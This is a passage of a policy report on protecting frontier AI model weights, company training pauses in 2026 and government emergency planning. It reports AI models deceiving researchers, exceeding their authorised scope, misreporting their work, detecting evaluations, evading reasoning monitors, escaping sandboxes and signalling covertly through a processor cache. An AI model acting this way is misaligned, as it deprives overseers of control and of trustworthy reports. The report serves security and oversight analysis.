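RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file. Even with that assumption, slow leaks remain a problem, because skilled state hackers often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. The number of people with access also matters as much as the size of the quota, since a thief could spread the work over many accounts. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, removing a terabyte would take 83 years through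 one account but 20 months through 50, or five months for a four-bit copy.

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a drive. It also doesn't protect research know-how, which can fit into a short message.

Legitimate users also have to share the limited connection. By a rough calculation, 50 gigabytes a year allows a few hundred tokens a second, which might be enough for a research group but not for millions of customers. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about the measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Either group could be right, depending on whether the model serves a laboratory or the public.

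Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the developer could reduce the bandwidth needed by removing the model's working notes from its answers, or by having the strongest model send out only a plan for weaker models to carry out elsewhere. They add that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. Smaller models with dangerous abilities would therefore need other protection.

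### Isolating the network

A stricter measure is to remove the outside connection. Under RAND's SL5, several people would have to approve anything that left the isolated network, and the total could not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. That limit is higher than SL4's for a one-terabyte model. The added protection comes from the human review and from a rule that any device used to carry data must hold at most a hundredth of the full weights.

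The design by Thiergart and colleagues places one isolated area inside another. Researchers and AI systems that do research would work on an outer network with no internet connection. That network would contain "weight enclaves," the only places where a program can access the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only tested and signed code. AI-written experiments would run outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

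This blocks a hacker who relies on a live connection from abroad, but a training file or replacement part can still carry an attack inside. The draft proposes holding all incoming data in a separate area for screening, but acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content from a sophisticated attacker.

The burden on researchers would be high. Some companies may want to train one model across several sites, but enclaves could not connect to each other directly over a network, so large transfers would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a company might synchronize some kinds of training once a day this way, but they acknowledge that distributed training may be impossible.

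Customers could not use a model on a network with no outside connection either. The draft accepts this because it is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, which might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. For public services, RAND imagined a sealed device that holds the weights and answers questions but has no way to output the weights. Banks and internet companies protect encryption keys with similar devices, but in 2024 RAND knew of none for AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still treats dedicated hardware of this general kind as something to develop, and argues that it could let governments use AI where today's confidential computing is not secure enough.

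### Rehearsing attacks

A rehearsed attack protects the weights only by showing the company where its other measures have failed, for example because someone forgot about a copy of the weights or found a way around the approval system. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team to attack the system and giving it the system's design, its code and an employee's login. At SL4, the company would also place software next to the weights that constantly tries to copy itself to the internet. If the software ever succeeded, the company would know that the weights are not fully isolated.

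Nevo wants government teams to attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception in ways that commercial testers cannot fully imitate. These exercises are among the less disruptive measures for researchers, although they create urgent repair work for engineers. RAND's experts were less convinced by decoys, such as a fake set of weights that triggers an alarm when opened, and many considered them ineffective.

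### What takes days, months and years

RAND does not give a timetable for each measure. The following division is an estimate based on what each one requires.

| Time | Measures |
|---|---|
| Days | Deleting spare copies; canceling access; requiring a second approval before anyone copies weights; limiting outbound traffic with software; taking a model out of service and storing it offline |
| Months | Building restricted interfaces and adapting research tools to them; moving weights to dedicated servers; installing hardware data limits; screening staff; hiring security specialists; arranging serious outside tests |
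| Years | New chips; shielded buildings; trustworthy supply chains; vetting that can resist a foreign state |

The measures in the first row depend on some groundwork. A company cannot cancel unnecessary access in a day if it has no list of who has access, and it cannot find stray copies quickly without software that tracks them. RAND's experts agreed strongly that such basic infrastructure makes the other measures more effective. The company also needs a large enough security team. RAND recommends at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, for SL3, and about 100 people for SL4.

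Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar division for research know-how. They think most companies could put the two lowest levels in place quickly and begin on the third today. The two highest levels would change how the organization works, and a company that might need them should start planning its buildings, staff vetting and supply chains now.

Storing a model offline is the strongest of the fast measures, because a remote hacker cannot download the weights from a disconnected drive. But the company cannot use the model while it is offline, and guards and trustworthy staff become more important, because anyone who takes the drive has the weights.

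### Why SL5 needs new chips and buildings

A company cannot add a missing security feature to a chip it has already bought, as it could with software. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can block access to their own memory, encrypt the data they exchange with each other and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, so an AI developer that wants them has to influence the design long before the chips go on sale.

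The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms where people handle highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and metal shielding keeps radio signals from escaping. All equipment uses cables because wireless devices are forbidden. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be in the secure area at all times. Much of this is difficult to add to a data center that is already running.

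Companies are building data centers at an unprecedented rate, so IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes this as an especially important time to address their security. If a site is finished without these features, its owner may later have to rebuild it or avoid using it for its most sensitive models. Nobody has settled how many existing sites could be converted, and Nevo proposes a study to find out.

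The published time estimates are roughly consistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. Nevo calls for a national program lasting two to three years. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), one of its leaders said the aim was three years at most, or by May 2028, so the target date has stayed the same or moved slightly later.

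These dates are goals and depend on work that companies and governments have not yet agreed to do. They also mark only when a company could choose SL5. Putting it into operation would take up to another six months, according to the draft standard. In June, the government restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release. A developer that waited for that sort of emergency before choosing SL5 would not have it operating in time.

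### The proposed sprint and the SL5 Task Force

Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND study, wrote his proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He argues that companies will not invest enough in security on their own, partly because others bear much of the harm when it fails and partly because a company that spends heavily on it may fall behind competitors that do not. He therefore wants the White House to coordinate a "sprint" by the defense, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and the main science funders.

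Most of the program would provide expertise and research that companies lack. The NSA and CISA would help developers audit their code for weaknesses. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would work on replacing unsafe software and proving mathematically that critical programs behave correctly. Other agencies would fund more secure chips, trace where components come from and share warnings about foreign spies.

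The most expensive part is a new kind of data center. The government would first study whether one is feasible, then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them, and finally build full-scale facilities for tens of billions of dollars. It would own the facilities and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The pilot sites are the part most relevant to an emergency. Nevo suggests that they could serve as secure "emergency" facilities for a model that is found to be dangerous only after training. A developer could move the model there instead of trying to rebuild its own data center. The pilots would presumably be ready before the full-scale facilities, and they would cost much less.

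Nevo stresses that creating the option of SL5 does not slow AI development, since nobody has to use it. This makes the plan easier to accept, but it does not answer his own argument about competition. If a company loses ground by adopting strict security today, it will still lose ground when the tools are available, unless using them becomes very little burden. He says the government could later require or reward their use, but the option would protect a model only if someone made that decision in time.

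The SL5 Task Force works on the same problem from the industry side. The nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology hosts it, and Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it. It started in March 2025 with about 40 people, and a year later its technical group alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers. The draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among the contributors, but this does not mean that they or their companies endorse it.

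The March 2026 draft covers only the measures that companies must begin years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to a NIST catalog of security controls, so that organizations already using the catalog can see what SL5 would add. They leave three large questions open, so a company that started building now would have to guess whether private vetting is good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data, and whether a long-distance connection can ever be safe from a top state attacker.

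Government standards are at an early stage too. A July workshop agenda from NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. NIST has since published a first draft of its own security analysis for AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Its recommendations could make weights safer only if developers adopt them.

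### How secure developers are now

No frontier developer appears to have reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice falls short of it and predicts that AI companies will automate much of their research before reaching it. Nevo judges that no existing facility or security plan would allow full use of a frontier model while also defending it against a high-priority operation by a capable state.

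It is less clear which level companies have reached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already apply many of the measures in the lower levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

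Nevo examined Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's published plans from 2025. Google DeepMind intended to apply SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave those models without adequate protection against criminal syndicates or the company's own staff. OpenAI's plan contained no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The companies may have since changed these plans or done more in practice than they promised.

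A company's promises are weak evidence of how secure it is. It may keep its best defenses secret so as not to help attackers, or it may announce a level that it has not reached. Only a thorough outside test could distinguish these cases, and a company has good reasons not to publish the results in detail. On the available evidence, a reasonable estimate puts the more careful developers around SL2 or SL3. That estimate is quite uncertain, and the evidence gives no confidence that they could stop a leading state.

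The July breach, in which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents reached another company's systems, is a reason to discount companies' own accounts of their isolation. As far as is publicly known, the breach did not expose any weights. But a cap or an isolated network protects weights only if the actual connections match the planned ones.

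## What have AI companies done on their own?

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld models, stopped training runs and suspended tests without a government order. The training halts lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and each company decided when to lift its own. Both companies had already written rules for handling dangerous models, but they imposed most of the halts in response to an incident rather than because a rule required it.

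### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company sets capability thresholds, which are abilities it would consider dangerous in a model, such as being able to carry out serious cyberattacks. It tests each new model against these thresholds and commits to putting certain safeguards in place before going further with any model that reaches one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of several dangers. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

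One example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17. OpenAI tested it on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, the engine that runs websites' code. The model got the target computer to run code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems but solved none of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI considered these mixed results enough to rate the model Critical.

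The main safeguard was a stricter default limit on risky cybersecurity requests. OpenAI concedes that this blocks some legitimate research and makes the model less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. Before employees used it more widely, the company better isolated its research systems and built "Control Room," a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them.

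All of this depends on tests that are getting harder to trust. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that behaves differently during a test could score below a threshold it has actually crossed. Zvi expects monitoring of written reasoning to lose its value where it matters most, although he accepts that it can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

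### What the frameworks promise about security and pausing

The frameworks vary in how thoroughly they address security. Nevo found gaps in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's 2025 plans. Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on outbound data. It aimed these controls mainly at non-state attackers, so they correspond roughly to the middle of RAND's scale.

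Anthropic had pledged to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, but it removed that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

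The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not make its rivals' models safer. But a commitment that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead is weakest when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

Critics also doubt that the documents guide what companies do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB-53 alongside its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that a company can file one document for the law and use another "for real." A company may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, such as wanting to make voluntary promises that it would not accept as legal duties. But having two makes it harder for outsiders to tell which promises the company would keep under pressure.

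### The halts and restrictions of 2026

| Date | Step | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview | Its skill at finding software flaws | About two months, until a more restricted version came out |
| August 7 | OpenAI stops internal work on Astra that misses new security requirements | Possible Critical cyber ability | Varied with the work; public release began September 3 |
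| August 18 (announced) | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | The July breach and signs of misbehavior | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 |
| August 31 (announced) | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and riskier training | Three break-ins by its models | Several weeks; some training still on hold at the announcement |
| September 20 | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
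| September 28 (confirmed) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 |
| November 30 (announced) | Anthropic delays its next large training run | No incident | At least six weeks |

The April case comes closest to what a framework is meant to produce, because Anthropic responded to what a model could do before anyone had misused it. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that the company cancelled the general release and in June offered a derived version with more restrictions. The less restricted Mythos 5 still went only to trusted partners.

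OpenAI's first August halt was also a response to what a model might be able to do. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Each team could resume by fixing its own security, so the halt was less disruptive than stopping all work until the slowest team was ready.

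The next two halts concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for succeeding. A model often uses software tools at this stage, so it can do damage long before release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not yet have finished the training meant to make them safe.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning intended for upcoming products. It kept its largest run on hold while it studied what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment," according to *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026). It restarted that run on August 28.

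Anthropic stopped letting outside testers run cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own evaluations. It also paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but that some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring tools. Stopping outside tests removed the immediate risk of another break-in, but for a time fewer independent people were examining the models.

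### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI's September pause was its broadest. On September 20, the company found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It stopped training, evaluating, and internally using its most capable models. It restarted 11 days later, on October 1, but did not announce this until October 23.

Before restarting model training, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through unknown software flaws and badly configured services, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

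In one experiment, agents in environments meant to be isolated from each other communicated through the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory, without a network connection or shared files. One agent could affect how quickly the other retrieved data, and the other could read these changes as a message. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses it found. Models in training now browse stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

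The search also helped people outside the company. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone recognized it as a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI contacted them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

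In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. A difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice, could still exist. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of October 22 neither had verified the fixes.

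### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

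GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later as a general release with some abilities restricted. Paying ChatGPT subscribers had access from the first day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the model for customers' hardest projects. Developers pay 20 percent less for it than for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. It also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses requests. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been far better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders cannot check this without comparable results for the unreleased model.

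### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its weights and make its models' behavior more reliable, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

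Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and it limited internal use of one model while testing continued. It had continued to release some models, and had announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, on November 9.

In recent months the company also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and it was moving more than 100 others. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had begun to require employees to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. This is close to RAND's advice to keep weights in a few well-guarded places.

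The most unusual part is a 14-day wait after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, the company will not use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. This is meant to give people time to study the model first. Employees may still use it for safety and security research if the company has found it safe for internal use.

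The two-week wait is an experiment, and Anthropic decides which models it covers. It may be hard to apply, since a tool written for security research could speed up other research too. Two weeks is also a short time to discover a hidden problem. Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to require a longer wait of roughly 60 to 90 days.

### What stopping costs, and who decides

The halts show that a developer can stop its own work, since it controls the computers. In September, OpenAI suspended training, testing and internal use of its best models at once. But a company can only do this after it notices a problem, so OpenAI could not respond this way during the days in July when it did not know what its agents were doing.

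Stopping also sets companies back, although they have published few figures. Heath reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it watches. Anthropic's chief executive wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each week of delay now means more lost progress.

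Anthropic went public on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In August, Heath had found it hard to imagine that a listed company could accept costs like OpenAI's without a strong market reaction. The essay announcing the delay also described how Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in several software companies fell that day. The rise in Anthropic's shares is therefore weak evidence that investors reward caution, but it counts against the idea that a listed company cannot afford to announce a delay.

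A larger weakness is that each company chooses when to act. OpenAI stopped training after a model reached the internet in September, but nothing obliges it to do the same next time. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February but still delayed a training run in November, and that delay does not oblige it to delay another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out.

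### The White House accord

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary, without depending on each company's judgment. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry credited it with the summer pauses. The commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively." In September, Amodei also called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

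On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

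An auditor could still help by telling a company's directors about a danger that its managers had played down. The accord also supports steps similar to Anthropic's earlier promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei says this work has begun, and OpenAI has matched the promise. Zvi argues that the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly because full access would expose trade secrets. Even an evaluator with full access can only report a problem, because the company still decides whether to stop.

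### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Leading AI companies could avoid losing ground to each other by pausing together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is one of the clearest violations. A deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until a certain date could look very much like such an agreement. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

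An agreement to limit competition can violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already chosen competition, and the association could not argue that competition itself was harmful.

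Companies can still act separately, and two developers may even pause in the same month if they have not agreed to do so. Anthropic's November announcement fits this pattern because any extension depends on the company's own progress on safety, not on what OpenAI does. The law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

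Encouragement from the White House would probably not protect a joint pause from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials gave the companies no immunity, because only Congress could grant it. Congress has created such exceptions before, including for some government-sponsored agreements under the Defense Production Act.

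It is uncertain how strictly a court would treat an agreement about AI safety. An agreement not to train larger models until their weights meet a certain security level might survive a legal challenge, because each company could still compete to meet it first. An agreement on release dates or computing power would be harder to defend. But antitrust law is not the reason a company acting alone chooses a delay of six weeks instead of six months. Amodei says six weeks is a substantial concession because his competitors are so close behind.

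## What have governments been asked to prepare, and how would an incident be handled?

Since early 2024, researchers have asked governments for similar preparations. They want officials who can see what AI companies are building, written plans for particular emergencies, a requirement that companies report incidents, and powers to act on those reports. The United States has adopted a few of these ideas, mostly in voluntary form. California and New York have passed laws with reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. But companies can report only the incidents they notice, and OpenAI took nine days to discover its own part in the July breach.

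### The Gladstone action plan

The State Department commissioned one of the earlier American plans from Gladstone AI. In that plan, *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned that AI was developing so fast that events could overtake an ordinary policy before it took effect. They spent 13 months on the plan and talked to more than 200 people, including British and Canadian officials and contacts at the frontier AI companies. The plan carries a disclaimer that its views are not the department's.

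The executive branch would begin with interim safeguards to reduce the risk over one to three years. A new AI Observatory would keep officials informed about the most advanced systems. Developers would have to follow provisional safety and security rules, overseen by a task force from several agencies. Export controls and other limits on the AI supply chain would keep the government's options open.

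These measures were meant to allow time for slower work. Officials would train staff, agree on the warning signs of an AI incident and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. The government would also fund safety research and develop concrete technical standards that it could later enforce by law.

Congress would then create a permanent system to apply from the fourth year. A new agency would license AI development, and developers could face civil and criminal liability for harm. The same legislation could define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents that threaten irreversible damage to national security. Eventually the United States would try to write similar safeguards into international law, with an international agency to check compliance.

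Harris and colleagues measured their safety margin in "breakout" time, meaning how long someone starting from scratch would need to train a model equal to the best existing one. Their example rules were designed to make matching GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions. If contingency planners need a year to prepare for a new kind of danger, that leaves them some slack. Every gain in training efficiency shortens the breakout time, so regulators would have to keep revising their thresholds, as Harris and colleagues expected.

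Under this sequence, emergency powers would arrive only with the permanent law, so in a crisis during the second or third year the government would have to rely on its interim rules and whatever contingency plans it had finished. By the time of the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic, two years and four months after the plan, the government had not put binding interim rules in place either.

Little of the plan has become policy. The United States has no licensing agency for AI, and the checks on new models that the White House introduced in 2026 are voluntary. Some of the plan's ideas have reappeared in weaker forms, such as the October guidance on incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, but it is hard to credit the plan with these because many other people were proposing similar things. Harris and colleagues admitted that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that excessive regulation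 could harm innovation. On their schedule, the interim period ends in February 2027, so most of the time they hoped to use has passed.

### Three emergencies to plan for

Five months after the Gladstone plan, Wasil and colleagues described three emergencies in some detail and asked what the US government could detect and do in each.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to automate much of its research, which then moves about ten times faster. Tests suggest the model can tell when someone is evaluating it and may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's network. The safety staff ask for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they think a less careful rival would get ahead of them. Before long, few people at the company understand the experiments being run there.

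Outsiders would see little of this, so Wasil and colleagues suggest roughly monthly interviews with researchers at the three to five leading developers, since those researchers would notice the change first. Government testers might also detect a jump in a model's research ability, but only if the company gave them access to unreleased models. In the first 48 hours after a warning, the government would halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. More speculatively, Wasil and colleagues imagine the government then taking over this kind of development and seeking a verifiable agreement with China.

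In the theft scenario, the developer has decided to stop for a few months because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state copies the weights during the delay, probably with an employee's help. The government then has few options, so a warning is only really useful if it comes before the theft. For example, intelligence agencies might intercept messages showing that a foreign government knows about the model and is planning an attack. Officials could then order a lockdown of the data center, approach the suspected attacker through diplomats, or disrupt its hacking operations before it attacks.

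In the biological weapons scenario, a company publishes a model's weights after its tests indicate that the safeguards will hold, although some of its scientists object. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and people start using the model to design pathogens and to buy the materials without setting off the usual checks. Officials might have learned of the scientists' doubts through interviews or a hotline, but they would have needed the authority to block publication or to demand a convincing safety case first. Wasil and colleagues would limit that authority to the few models that pose a credible threat.

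Government officials can also fail to act on a warning. A junior official who hears about a dangerous model may not know whom to call, and a senior official may not understand why a model that is good at AI research is a national security problem. Wasil and colleagues recommend a permanent office for AI emergencies, a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an emergency, and auditors stationed inside AI companies like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also want written plans that people can follow under pressure, and regular drills to test them. Each plan would list the events that trigger it, the agency responsible, and contact details for AI companies and computing providers.

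Mint reported that in the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held emergency briefings with bank executives about the cybersecurity risks of Claude Mythos Preview. Warning the banks quickly was easy in this case because Anthropic had publicly restricted the model. Officials would find it much harder to learn about a model that a company was using only internally.

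The July breach supports the emphasis on interviewing ordinary employees. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in May. A formal report from the company's leaders would probably have left them out, but an interviewer might have heard about them from the team. However, interviews depend on candor, and employees may fear retaliation for speaking openly.

All three scenarios are far more extreme than anything that happened in 2026. They also rely on contested assumptions, for example that AI will greatly speed up its own development. Wasil and colleagues reply that a threat only needs to be plausible to justify planning for it, which is how governments already treat terrorism and pandemics. This is reasonable, but a government that prepared only for these three scenarios would have had no plan for the July breach, which was serious but ended in two days and killed nobody.

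### What Washington has set up since

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to design a framework for developers to consult the government before releasing a frontier model. The agencies had until August 1, and developers' participation would be voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order also provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse and gives state and local authorities more access to defensive AI tools.

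Under the framework, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. The White House discussed the details with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish them, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. He calls the framework a de facto licensing system, although the order describes it as voluntary.

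Semafor defends some of the secrecy, arguing that the government has no reliable safety test to hide and that the framework is useful mainly because it gives officials an early look at what is coming, including new ways to attack and defend computers. That is a fair reason to keep test results private, but a weaker one for keeping the procedure private, because a cloud provider or a state emergency office cannot rehearse its part in a plan it has never seen.

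The framework has a larger gap because AI companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore wants the government to assess powerful internal models whether or not the company plans to sell them. A check 30 days before release would have missed the research model behind most of the activity in the July breach.

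After OpenAI disclosed the breach, the president began to consider tighter controls. *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported on July 29 that he wanted to balance safety against staying ahead of China. A few days earlier, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) had discussed the 18-day loss of Anthropic's two models in June and called for intermediate options. Written plans could provide them by matching milder responses to milder dangers in advance.

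Several proposals from 2026 aim to fill gaps in the voluntary framework. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give federal agencies six months to publish a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would be modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. A common scale would stop each developer from deciding for itself when a model is dangerous. Six months seems optimistic, because OpenAI had to make a judgment call about GPT-6.2 Astra after mixed test results, and agencies would face the same problem for biological weapons and loss of control as well.

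Fist, Khan and colleagues are less sure that the government should restrain AI at all. Their paper for the Institute for Progress, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposes measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger turns out to be small. These include giving the government a clearer view of automated AI research and improving its ability to respond. If slowing down became necessary, they would have the government set thresholds for dangerous research and give companies that crossed one incentives to move resources into safer work. They doubt the government could do this without preparing now.

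The most recent proposal concerns the companies' own defenses. On November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Nevo's proposed sprint toward SL5 starts from a similar concern.

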